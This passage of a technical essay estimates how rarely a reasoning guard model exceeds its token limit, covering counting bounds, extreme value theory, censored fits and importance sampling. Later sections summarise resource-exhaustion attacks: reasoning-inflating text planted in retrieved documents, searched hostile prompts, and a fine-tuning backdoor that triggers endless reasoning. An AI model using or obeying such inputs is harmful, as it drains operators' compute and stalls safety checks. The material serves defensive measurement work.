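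Ordinary moderation requests rarely need long step-by-step work. Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that a small reasoning guard for text and images wrote about 100 tokens per check on standard moderation tests. Output length had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), unrestricted reasoning made guard models take 170.7% longer on average than models that didn't reason, and limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the extra time to 34.9%. These figures help estimate the computing bill for a normal day. But an average of 100 tokens can include an occasional run of 8,192, and the operator still needs a way to estimate how rare such runs are.

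### Counting runs without an exceedance

Suppose the tester makes *N* independent runs and none exceeds 5,200 tokens. If the true exceedance probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

For 3,000 runs the bound is about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, so it holds for both power laws and loops. Halving the bound doubles the number of runs required. The table assumes that an average test run of the invented guard generates 500 tokens, which takes 5.8 seconds when runs go one at a time, and that the operator needs a million verdicts a day.

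| 95% upper bound | Runs needed, with no exceedance | Time on one processor | Average exceedances a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 29 minutes | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2 days | 100 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million | 200 days | 1 |

At a rate of 0.1%, the guard would run out of tokens about once every 86 seconds. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean runs can't establish that. Processing many requests together would shorten the testing considerably, and the operator could also count how often the guard exceeds the token limit in live traffic. If one test run exceeds the limit, the tester needs about 4,740 runs instead of 3,000 to support the same 0.1% bound.

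The runs also have to be independent draws from the operator's traffic, which repeated runs of a few prompts are not. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a puzzle that makes the guard exceed 5,200 tokens 90% of the time, and no other request ever does. A test of 3,000 randomly drawn requests, run once each, has a 93% chance of finding a long run. A test of 30 requests, run 100 times each, has a 97% chance of including no puzzle and therefore finding no long runs. For this reason, *The Price of Thinking* counts its 150 calls on 30 problems as 30 independent units and reports no 99th percentile for fewer than 100 problems. When an event never happened in 30 problems with one call each, the two-sided 95% interval for its rate still extended to 11.6%.

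The zero-failure bound also applies only to the traffic claim. A tester who runs one request 3,000 times without an exceedance can bound that request's exceedance rate at 0.1%, but the test gives no bound for any other request.

### Requests that an attacker chooses

Timing analysts use the term "representativity" for how well test conditions match operating conditions. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean point out that there may be no single sample that represents everything a system will meet in future. Logs of ordinary requests are a reasonable sample of next week's ordinary requests, but not of an attacker's requests, which are deliberately different.

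Attacks meant only to change a model's verdict can also increase the number of tokens it needs. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), OpenAI's o3, set to low reasoning effort, rated the risk of queries. It needed an estimated 46 tokens to return a usable score for simple harmless queries and 117 for queries with an adversarial string attached. A budget based on the harmless queries would have been too small for many of the hostile ones, even though the method that produced the strings was designed to defeat safety training, not to prolong reasoning.

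More testing on ordinary traffic doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one request in ten million makes the invented guard run to its limit every time. A test of three million random requests has about a 74% chance of including no such request. The operator could then correctly report, with 95% confidence, that at most one in a million ordinary requests has this effect. An attacker who found such a request could still make every check run to the limit.

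## Extrapolating to rare long runs with extreme value theory

An operator who relies on counting alone needs about three million test runs, none longer than a given length, to show that fewer than one run in a million exceeds that length. Measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis tries to support the same claim with far fewer runs. It fits a curve to the longest runs in a test and extends the curve to lengths that no test run reached. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For the invented guard, the method would estimate how often a token limit cuts off a check when this happens too rarely to count.

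### From test runs to a one-in-a-million length

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean set out the steps of the method. For the invented guard, they might go as follows:

1. Run the guard 30,000 times on requests from the logs, with a fresh seed each time, and record the lengths in order.
2. Check that the runs are independent, or only weakly dependent, and that the distribution of lengths stays the same throughout the test.
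3. Select the extreme values. One option is to divide the runs into blocks of 50 and keep the longest run in each, which gives 600 block maxima. The other is to choose a threshold, such as 2,000 tokens, and keep every run that exceeds it.
4. Fit a curve to the selected values.
5. Test the fit, for example by plotting the quantiles of the data against those of the curve.
6. Read off the length that the curve exceeds with the chosen probability.

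Step 4 relies on a theorem about maxima that resembles the central limit theorem. The central limit theorem explains why averages of large samples usually follow a normal distribution, whatever distribution the individual values have. Similarly, if the distribution of a block's largest value, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed form as the blocks grow, that form belongs to a single family, the generalised extreme value distribution.

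Values above a high threshold follow a related curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. If *u* is the threshold and *y* is the number of tokens beyond it, then

P(*L* > *u* + *y* | *L* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ, measured in tokens, sets how far runs typically go past the threshold. The shape ξ determines how quickly longer runs become rare:

- If ξ is negative, the tail has an end, and no run can exceed *u* − σ/ξ.
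- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the chance of a long run falls only as a power of its length.

Let ζ be the fraction of runs that exceed the threshold. The length that a run exceeds with probability *p* is then

*u* + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/*p*)^ξ − 1],

or *u* + σ ln(ζ/*p*) when ξ is zero. The block method uses the same shape parameter, but its curve describes the longest of 50 runs. To find the length that one run in a million exceeds, the tester has to look for the length that about one block in 20,000 exceeds.

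Suppose 5% of the hypothetical guard's test runs exceed 2,000 tokens and the scale is 800. The results for four possible shapes are:

| Shape ξ | Length exceeded once in 1,000 runs | Length exceeded once in a million runs | Chance of exceeding 5,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4,600 | 7,300 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 5,100 | 10,700 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 5,800 | 17,600 | 0.17% |
| 0.3 | 8,000 | 67,800 | 0.36% |

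For a one-in-1,000 run, the highest and lowest lengths differ by less than a factor of two, and a test of 30,000 runs would contain about 30 that long to check against. For a one-in-a-million run, they differ by a factor of nine, and the test would probably contain no run that rare.

The power law from the chatbot experiment described earlier would make the shape even larger. A tail that falls as 1/*n*ᵅ has a shape of 1/α, so in the simplest case, where α is 1, the shape is also 1. With the same threshold and scale, the one-in-a-million length would be about 40 million tokens.

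### Whether token counts meet the statistical conditions

Independence is easier to achieve for token counts than for running times. A processor that heats up can slow several runs in a row, and Takano declined to fit a tail to the scan matcher's timings because successive ones were too correlated. If the guard gets a fresh seed for every call and its output doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, the length of one run doesn't affect the next.

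The requests may still be related. An agent that keeps failing to install a package may propose nearly the same command 20 times, and a log replayed in order would then contain clusters of runs with similar lengths. Extreme value theory can work with weakly dependent data if the distribution is stable. With the threshold method, the tester can keep only the longest run in each cluster. Shuffling the data is riskier. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe experiments in which resampling made dependence harder to detect and lowered the estimates, sometimes to unsafe levels.

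A stable distribution requires a fixed model, fixed settings and a steady mix of requests. If the operator adds a new kind of agent halfway through the test, the second half comes from a different distribution. Even a steady mix can make the fit unreliable when its parts differ greatly. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean discuss a train-control program in which fitting one curve to the pooled timings of two paths gave lower estimates than fitting either path alone. They suggest that when there are few paths, engineers can fit each one separately and take the highest curve at every probability. For a guard, that would mean a separate fit for every request, which is feasible only if requests come from a short list.

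The theorem also requires the longest lengths to settle into one of its three forms, and some plausible distributions never do. No value of ξ describes the tail of the log-t distribution, for example, which fitted most prompts in the chatbot experiment. The method can also miss permanent loops. If one run in 100,000 enters a loop and never ends, about ten runs in a million have no finite length, so there is no finite one-in-a-million length to estimate. Yet a test of 30,000 runs has a 74% chance of containing no such loop, and the curve could then fit the observed runs very well.

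### Representativity

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call a sample of test inputs and hardware states representative of a future scenario if the pWCET distribution it yields matches or lies above the one the scenario would yield. They stress that passing the statistical tests does not establish this. A sample can be independent and stable and fit the curve perfectly, yet contain none of the requests that will matter.

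They illustrate the danger with two imaginary programs. In the first, each of ten instructions takes a random time of one to six cycles, so the total behaves like the sum of ten dice. A tester will almost never see ten sixes, but 1,000 runs are enough to estimate how rare they are, because the extreme total consists of small variations that the tester has seen many times. The second program has ten inputs, each with six possible values. It normally takes between 10 and 60 units of time, but one combination of inputs out of about 60 million makes it take 600. A curve fitted to 1,000 random tests would extrapolate from the small variations and miss the 600.

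A guard model contains both kinds of variation. Its sampled tokens are random like the dice, and timing engineers deliberately add that kind of randomness to their hardware. Extreme value theory therefore has a reasonable basis for a single fixed request, provided that long runs result from many small choices rather than a rare loop. The choice of request resembles the second program. Thousands of runs on ordinary shell commands cannot be used to predict how the guard would react to a logic puzzle hidden in a script.

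An attacker makes this worse by deliberately searching for the rare combination. The theorem describes the largest of many draws from one distribution, but an attacker can replace that distribution after the test ends. Even an excellent fit to one week's runs may therefore have no bearing on the next week's. Adding known attacks to the test helps only against similar attacks.

*Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis for Multi-path Programs*, by Cucu-Grosjean, Santinelli and colleagues, established the modern form of the method. It argues that users can't be expected to supply the worst inputs, or even statistically representative ones, because they generally don't know what the program will receive in use. The method therefore requires the platform to prevent input values from affecting the timing of a path. During testing, for example, a division always takes as long as the slowest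 possible division. The remaining variation comes from deliberately randomized hardware. The method needed at most 650 runs for each of the paper's test programs.

Another technique in the survey pads a program with extra memory accesses so that every path takes at least as long as the slowest one. The equivalent for a guard would be to make every request use as many tokens as the worst request. Nobody knows which request that is, so the operator would have to run every check to the token limit, which would make the lengths predictable but every check as slow as possible.

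### What timing engineers disagree about

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe a 2009 experiment on more than 100 programs in which extreme value theory predicted later extreme run times much better than the longest time observed in testing did. For some programs, however, very long runs were more frequent than the fitted curve predicted.

Reineke objected in 2014 that random cache placement, which engineers had introduced partly to support the method, could itself create rare slow cases. For example, one random layout in a million might cause a very large number of cache misses, and a normal test would never include it. Mezzetti and colleagues replied that other researchers were developing techniques to identify such layouts in advance, so that engineers could do enough runs to observe them. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean conclude that none of these techniques yet gives trustworthy results for realistic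 programs. The number of runs is also a problem. To have only a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an event with a probability of one in a million, a tester needs about 20 million runs, which is more than counting alone would take. Rare loops in a guard model raise the same difficulty.

A second dispute concerns the shape parameter. Abella and colleagues argued in 2017 that real-time programs always finish, so engineers can rule out heavy tails and safely set the shape to zero. This gives an exponential tail, which overestimates the risk if the real tail has an end. Lima and colleagues had found programs with negative, zero and positive shapes, and some that fitted none of the three forms. Silva and colleagues tested both fixing the shape at zero and estimating it from the data, using artificial data. Fixing it at zero worked well when the true shape was zero or negative but gave estimates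 that were too low when it was positive. Estimating it from the data was unreliable throughout.

A token limit of 8,192 makes every run of a guard finish, but the tail may still be heavy between 2,000 and 8,192 tokens, so the argument that programs always finish doesn't help the operator much. In the worked example, if the true shape is 0.3 and the operator assumes zero, they estimate a 0.09% chance of exceeding 5,200 tokens when the true chance is 0.36%. At a million checks a day, they would expect about 900 interruptions and get about 3,600.

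The choice of tail can matter far more at lower probabilities. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean cite an experiment on a timer in which the data fitted both a curve with an exponential tail and one with a heavy tail. For a probability of one in ten million, the curves predicted times of 2.5 and 11.3 milliseconds. For one in a billion, they predicted 7.7 and 5,900 milliseconds. Such a large disagreement is unsurprising because the fit used only 24 extreme values, but a goodness-of-fit test could not show which curve was right.

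In a 2017 review that the survey summarises, Gil and colleagues grouped the open problems into three kinds: obtaining representative observations, applying extreme value theory in a trustworthy way, and interpreting the results. More runs and better statistics can help with applying the theory, but not with obtaining representative observations.

### How many runs a shape estimate needs

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined how easily tail estimates for language models go wrong. Zhou used toxicity scores of text written by four small models to test whether the shape parameter revealed differences that the average and the size of the tail did not. The study didn't measure token counts, but the statistical difficulties are the same whatever quantity is measured.

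With *m* values above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√*m*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between the shapes of two samples, at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs at least

*m* ≥ 15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

values above the threshold. For a difference of 0.1 and shapes near zero, that is about 1,570. If 5% of runs exceed the threshold, each sample needs 31,400 runs. Zhou describes this number as necessary but not sufficient, because the study's own, stricter rule detected a true difference of 0.1 in artificial data only about 46% of the time.

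For the invented guard, 31,400 runs of average length would take about two days on one processor. With a test of 3,000 runs, only 150 would exceed the threshold, and the estimated shape would have a margin of about ±0.16. If the estimate is zero and the scale stays at 800, the one-in-a-million length could be from 6,100 to 25,200 tokens. With 31,400 runs, the range narrows to between 8,700 and 13,500, assuming the curve is the right one.

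Zhou's pilot study shows that using too few runs can exaggerate the difference between two models' estimated shapes. It compared a model with a copy that had noise added to its input representations, using 2,000 prompts for each and 100 values above the threshold. The estimated shapes were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. Both pilot samples had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

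The choice of threshold can also produce a spurious result. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, and two models appeared to differ at only one of them, by 0.139. The estimated shapes varied so much between thresholds that this difference was probably noise. A tester can check for this by refitting the curve at higher thresholds. If a generalised Pareto curve is correct above one threshold, its shape, ξ, should be the same above any higher one, and its scale should change by ξ times the increase in the threshold. With a shape of 0.1, moving the hypothetical guard's threshold from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens should raise the scale from 800 to 900. If the shape changes substantially, the tester shouldn't extrapolate from it.

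### Runs that stop at the token limit

Zhou also found that a ceiling on the measurements can distort the estimated shape of the tail. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and very toxic texts scored just below 1. For one model, the estimated shape was 1.21 with the threshold at the 95th percentile, which suggests an extremely heavy tail, but −1.01 at the 99th, which suggests a tail that ends abruptly. Converting the scores to a scale without a ceiling changed the 99th-percentile estimate to −0.18. Zhou explains the negative value mathematically: standard fitting methods push the estimated shape towards −1 as the threshold approaches a ceiling where values pile up.

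Zhou's result suggests that a token limit should distort the fit in the same way, although the study didn't test this. Every run that reaches the limit is recorded as exactly 8,192 tokens long. If the tester treats those lengths as complete, the fitted curve may end near the limit, reflecting the software's cut-off rather than how much the model would have written. Changing the scale wouldn't fix this, because all the interrupted runs would still share one value.

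The standard statistical remedy is to treat the interrupted runs as censored. In the fit, a run that finished at *y* tokens beyond the threshold contributes *g*(*y*), the density of the curve at that point. An interrupted run contributes *S*(*c* − *u*), the probability that the curve gives to going past the test's limit *c*. If *k* runs reached the limit, the tester chooses the scale and shape that maximise

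Σ log *g*(*y*ᵢ) + *k* log *S*(*c* − *u*),

where the sum covers only the finished runs.

When the shape is zero, the best scale is the total number of tokens beyond the threshold in all runs, divided by the number of runs that passed the threshold and finished. Suppose 1,000 of the guard's 20,000 test runs exceed 2,000 tokens. Of these, 916 finish, on average 1,932 tokens past the threshold, and 84 stop at 8,192 tokens, which is 6,192 past it.

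| Treatment of the 84 interrupted runs | Scale | Length exceeded once in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1,932 | 22,900 |
| Treat them as finished | 2,290 | 26,800 |
| Treat them as censored | 2,500 | 29,000 |

The censored fit still assumes that interrupted runs would have followed the same curve as the others. Runs stuck in loops would not, so the tester should count them separately. An operator who only wants to know how often the guard exceeds 5,200 tokens may not need a curve, because a rate of around one in 1,000 is high enough to estimate by counting runs directly.

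### A program with bounded loops

Extrapolation works much better when a program does nearly the same amount of work on every input. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a radar system that estimates the positions of people's joints, for example to detect falls in a bathroom where residents wouldn't accept a camera. The size of a human body limits how much of the radar data the program has to search. The program also handles at most a fixed number of people and makes 51 measurements for each, so its loops have known bounds.

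Zheng and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi to run each of five quality settings on 10,000 radar frames, then fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the slowest 5% of run times for each setting. All five shape parameters were slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.08. The one-in-a-million run times estimated from these curves were close to the limits the team had already set by adding a 5% margin to a high percentile of their measurements. Those limits ranged from 13.8 to 54.8 milliseconds, and the estimates were only 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds higher.

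Even this favourable case gave no guarantee. For four of the five settings, the estimated one-in-a-million time was longer than the deadline, though no frame in the test missed it, so Zheng and colleagues describe their limits as probabilistic. The fitted curve also applied only to a computer running nothing else. When they ran other programs that used the memory and cache heavily, 2.1% of frames missed a 45-millisecond deadline. The slowest frame took 46.8 milliseconds, longer than the curve's one-in-a-million time of 45.3.

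The guard's decode loop also has a bound, but the guard stays far below it on most requests and may reach it on a few. Its run lengths therefore vary with the text under review much more than the radar program's run times vary with the scene.

### Bounds that don't assume a tail shape

Some timing engineers avoid choosing a threshold or a shape by using inequalities that hold for every distribution. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds *b* with probability at most its average divided by *b*. If the invented guard generates 500 tokens on average, at most 500/5,200, or 9.6%, of its runs can reach 5,200. Raising the lengths to a power *k* often gives a lower bound:

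P(*L* ≥ *b*) ≤ E[*L*ᵏ]/*b*ᵏ.

If run lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 tokens, a power of 10 gives the tightest bound, which puts the probability of a run exceeding 5,200 tokens at no more than 0.025%. The true probability is 0.003%, so the bound is safe but about eight times too high.

Very long runs have a large effect on high powers, which makes the bound loose for heavy tails. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, replace the power with functions based on the arctangent or hyperbolic tangent. These functions level off as times increase, so a single extreme value counts for less. They tested the functions on five parts of the Autoware driving software. They estimated the time that one run in 100,000 would exceed from 10,000 timings of each part, and checked the result against a million timings,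 which took about two weeks to collect. Their estimates were 1.09 to 1.37 times the reference value, compared with 1.12 to 1.43 for the older method based on powers.

The guarantee applies only if the tester knows the true average of *L*ᵏ, but a tester who has only a sample must estimate it. If the longest run in a sample is 3,000 tokens, the estimated average can't exceed 3,000ᵏ, so the calculated chance of reaching 5,200 tokens is at most (3,000/5,200)ᵏ. Raising *k* makes this as small as the tester likes, even though the sample contains no evidence about runs of 5,200 tokens. Toba and colleagues restrict *k* to prevent such underestimates, and they saw none in their experiments. They leave open how to ensure that the sample is representative. They did not test the method on language models, and a sample without loops or attacks would make its estimates too low, as it would with a fitted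 curve.

### Making rare outputs more common

When an event is too rare to observe, a tester can make it more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this technique, called importance sampling, to measure how often models give harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. Each answer *x* then received a weight equal to its probability *p*(*x*) under the original model divided by its probability *q*(*x*) under the altered one. If *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *N* answers is

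(1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ).

On average, this estimate equals the original model's true rate of harmful answers. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues tested harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, but not length. In principle, their method could cover length by setting *h* to 1 when a run exceeds 5,200 tokens. But the weight is a product with one factor for every token. If each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01, the total factor is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 3 × 10²² after 5,200. A few enormous weights would then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this growth by letting the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest. That could work for length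 too if the opening of the reasoning largely determines its length.

An operator with access to the guard's token probabilities could also try preventing the model from stopping. At each step *t*, the software would record the probability *p*ₜ of the end token and then draw from the other tokens only. After *n* steps, the product

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a run on that request exceeds *n* tokens. It is at least as precise as recording whether one ordinary run exceeded *n*, but it always costs *n* tokens, where an ordinary run might stop after 500. Rare loops would still be hard to find, because the model has to draw the tokens that lead into one.

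Both adaptations estimate the risk for one request at a time, but similar requests may carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If reasoning length is equally sensitive, an accurate estimate for one shell command would be a poor guide to the risk for a slightly different one.

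### Forecasts for unseen requests

Angell and colleagues also applied extreme value theory to the risks of individual queries, to predict the average and worst-case risk on queries outside their test set. They present this as an improvement on a 2025 forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which relied on hand-crafted proxies for each query's risk. For a guard, the same approach would estimate each request's chance of exceeding 5,200 tokens, fit a curve to the highest of those chances, and predict the highest chance among the next million requests. The forecast again depends on future requests resembling those in the test.

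*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the attacker's situation by extrapolating from a search for bad inputs. The search used a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly changes inputs and keeps those that bring it closer to a goal. Here the goal was to find pairs of secret inputs that made a Java program execute very different numbers of instructions, since an attacker could use the difference to learn about the secrets.

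Their worked example is a function that compares passwords. In its first 3,226 attempts, the fuzzer found a largest difference of 69 instructions. A curve with an exponential tail, fitted to only 13 extreme values, predicted a maximum of 43.3 over 1,000 attempts, which was less than the 69 already found, and 73.3 over 20,000. The fuzzer reached 84 within the next 1,000 attempts and 96 within the next 5,000.

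Baez and colleagues obtained their best results with a different distribution, and report that their extrapolations overestimated the largest differences by 32.8% to 206.8%. But a fuzzer chooses inputs based on its earlier attempts, so successive results are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. The forecast also applies to only one search method, and an attacker with a better one could find a worse input on the first try.

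## Searching for inputs that cause the longest reasoning

Attackers can try an input, see how long the model takes, and use the result to choose the next one. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Inducing Overthink*. With only about 60 queries per model, they found inputs that made several reasoning models write thousands of extra tokens. Random testing finds such inputs only if they are common. In the earlier example, one request in ten million made the invented guard run to its limit, and three million random requests would probably have missed it. Testers therefore also have to search for these inputs to learn how long an attacker could keep a guard reasoning.

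### A lower bound on the worst case

Let *S* be the set of input-and-seed pairs that a search has tried. Since *S* is only part of the set of all possible pairs,

max of *L*(*x*, *r*) over *S* ≤ max of *L*(*x*, *r*) over all inputs and seeds.

The longest run found is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. A better search can raise this bound, but it can't establish an upper bound.

If the guard samples from its whole vocabulary, the operator already knows that its maximum reasoning length is the token limit. Searching is still useful for testing the per-input claim that no input makes the guard exceed 6,000 tokens with a probability above 0.001. A search can disprove this claim by finding one counterexample, but it can't prove the claim unless it tests every possible input.

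A single long run doesn't disprove the claim either. Even if every input meets the claim, a search of 1,000 runs may have a 63% chance of producing at least one run that long, as in the earlier example. The tester should therefore rerun the most promising inputs with fresh seeds. If two or more of 20 fresh runs on an input exceed 6,000 tokens, the claim is probably false, because an input that meets it would produce that result at most about once in 5,300 such tests.

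### The amplification factor

Researchers usually report the effect of an attack as a ratio. Gu and colleagues call it the amplification factor and define it as

amplification factor = *M*(hostile input) / median of *M* over comparable ordinary inputs,

where *M* is the quantity measured, such as tokens, seconds or energy. If the attacker made the hostile input by altering an ordinary one, the unaltered version supplies the denominator.

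The result depends heavily on which ordinary inputs the hostile one is compared with. Suppose a hostile script makes the hypothetical guard write 6,000 tokens, while ordinary scripts of the same kind take a median of 400, a factor of 15. A tester who compared the hostile script with one-line commands that take 150 tokens would report a factor of 40 for the same run. Gu and colleagues ask for ordinary inputs that match the hostile one in task type and usual output length, with both run on the same model with the same settings, hardware and load.

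They add three rules. Testers should not use the length or time measured under attack to choose the baseline, because the attack would then affect the number its own result is divided by. They should not count repeated timings of one hostile input as separate attacks, because 50 timings of one script measure the noise in timing that script, not how much attacks differ. If they divide every result by the same median, they should not present the ratios as before-and-after comparisons of individual inputs. The survey also recommends stating the baseline itself when it is very small, since the small baseline may explain a large factor.

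### Attacks through retrieved documents

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OVERTHINK*, increased the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of up to 46. Their attacker can't see inside the model or change the user's question, but controls a document that the model retrieves to answer it. The material added to the document makes the model do a lot of irrelevant reasoning, which the user usually doesn't see. They tested nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, on 350 questions from three collections. The results for o1 were:

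| Questions | Usual reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| FreshQA (facts from web pages) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| MuSR, placing objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| MuSR, allocating teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The attack lengthens reasoning by a factor of 6 to 46, but the total length under attack hardly changes. The attack adds roughly the same amount of reasoning each time, so the factor is highest, at 46, on questions that o1 normally answers with very little reasoning. For an operator with a deadline, the absolute length matters more than the factor.

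The attack left o1's answers largely intact, and all its SQuAD answers were still correct. Other models' reasoning grew less than o1's. On SQuAD, it grew by factors ranging from 13 for Mistral's reasoning model to 39 for Gemini 2.5. On the MuSR questions, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled. In a single trial on the public ChatGPT website, the response time rose from 11 seconds to 93.

Kumar and colleagues also compared versions of the attack on five FreshQA questions. A general-purpose version made o1 write 7,313 reasoning tokens on average, and a version improved by automated search made it write 13,555. A tester who tried only the first version would have seen just over half as many tokens as the second produced. With o1 set to low reasoning effort, the general-purpose version made it write 4,940 tokens, still about 14 times the 345 it normally used at that setting.

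### Attacks through the prompt

Wang, Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the whole prompt and sees only the model's output. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the less successful inputs in a population with variations on the best. They ran it against four models and compared the results with those from unaltered mathematics problems. Their headline factor of 26.1 comes from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

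| Model | Longest ordinary run on MATH | Longest run found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 467 | 12,206 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6,775 | 18,011 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 9,016 | 22,303 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 1,039 | 2,198 | 2.1 |

Qwen3-Thinking produced nearly twice as much text as DeepSeek-R1 under attack, but its ratio is about a tenth as large because its ordinary runs were already long. Each ratio compares two maxima, so it depends on just two runs. When the team repeated the search ten times on MATH with different starting problems, the longest run averaged 29,632 tokens, only about three times the 9,952 for the unaltered problems, while average lengths rose by a factor of about eight.

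In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-looking hostile prompts. The training used the internal states of an open model, but the attacker needs no access to the target beyond sending it text. The researchers tested the prompts on ten models, eight of them reasoning models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The most effective set of prompts produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens across the reasoning models.

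The paper reports that attacks make the models' reasoning six to seven times as long as it is for ordinary queries. Its baseline is the average of two sets of ordinary questions. The models used 1,222 reasoning tokens on the easier set and 4,276 on the harder one, so the factor would be about 16 against the first and 4.5 against the second. It would be only 1.6 against competition mathematics problems. These are hard but not adversarial, and they took 12,338 tokens, more than half as many as an attack.

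*ReasoningBomb* also reports a ratio of 286.7 between the length of the output and the length of the attacker's prompt. Gu and colleagues point out that this is not an amplification factor, because it doesn't compare the attack with an ordinary request. A one-line request for a long story could also have a high ratio.

Guard models are vulnerable too. Gu and colleagues report that the guardrail attacks mentioned earlier, which multiplied token use by 13 to 63, also multiplied latency by up to 148.

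### Long reasoning planted in training

An attacker can also change the model itself. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter part of a model's fine-tuning data, for example by contaminating a public dataset. The altered data trains the model to reason at great length whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and to behave more or less normally otherwise.

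They tested this on six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With the most verbose version of the attack, the altered models produced reasoning 11 to 18 times as long with the phrase as without it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 51 to 64 times as long on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In tests on two of the models, altering a tenth of the training examples was enough to make the attack work every time. The two largest models kept most or all of their accuracy when the phrase was present, but some of the smaller ones became much less accurate.

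Ordinary test runs would almost certainly miss this, because the phrase is rare by design. An operator who fine-tunes a guard model on outside data therefore has to consider where the data came from as well as how the finished model behaves.

### When the factor measures the limit

An attack that always runs to the token limit gives a factor that depends mainly on the limit:

measured factor = min(length without a limit, token limit) / usual length.

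Suppose the hypothetical guard usually writes 400 tokens, and an attack would keep it writing forever. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the attack increases its output by a factor of about 20. Doubling the limit to 16,384 raises the factor to about 41, and lowering it to 5,200 reduces the factor to 13, even though the model and the attack stay the same. Someone comparing two guards by this factor could easily mistake a lower token limit for better resistance to attacks.

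In *ReasoningBomb*, one set of prompts made NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 write 32,530 tokens on average, close to the tests' limit of about 32,000. Three runs of the same prompt typically stayed within about 350 tokens of their midpoint. On MiniMax-M2, the same prompts produced 26,471 tokens on average, with a typical spread of about 7,400 either way. Nemotron's figure is more consistent, but because it is so close to the limit, it is a weaker guide to how long the model would have continued without one.

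An attack that lengthens reasoning by even a small factor can make a guard miss its deadline. The hypothetical guard can write about 5,260 tokens in 60 seconds, so its verdict will be late if an attack makes a 400-token check more than about 13 times as long. Because a late verdict is already useless, a factor of 46 would not make it any worse.

### Detectors and enforced limits

An operator could try to recognise hostile inputs and reject them before they use much compute. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B as the target. One detector checked the prompt, using a filter for unnatural text and GPT-4o as a judge, and flagged 0.2% of the hostile prompts. Another used GPT-4o to check the first 2,000 tokens of the output and flagged 1.3%. Together they flagged only 1.6%.

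The output detector also flagged 1.1% of the competition mathematics problems, nearly the same rate as for the attacks. It could barely distinguish hostile prompts from hard problems, perhaps because the early reasoning looks much the same. In both cases, the model makes a long, coherent attempt to solve something difficult.

These results support using a limit that the software enforces. Gu and colleagues argue that attackers can optimise their inputs against a detector's errors, whereas a limit doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If an attacker sends the invented guard 1,000 hostile inputs, a detector with this miss rate lets 984 through, but the token limit still stops every one that reaches 8,192 tokens. The limit also cuts off honest checks that need more tokens, and the operator decides how many.

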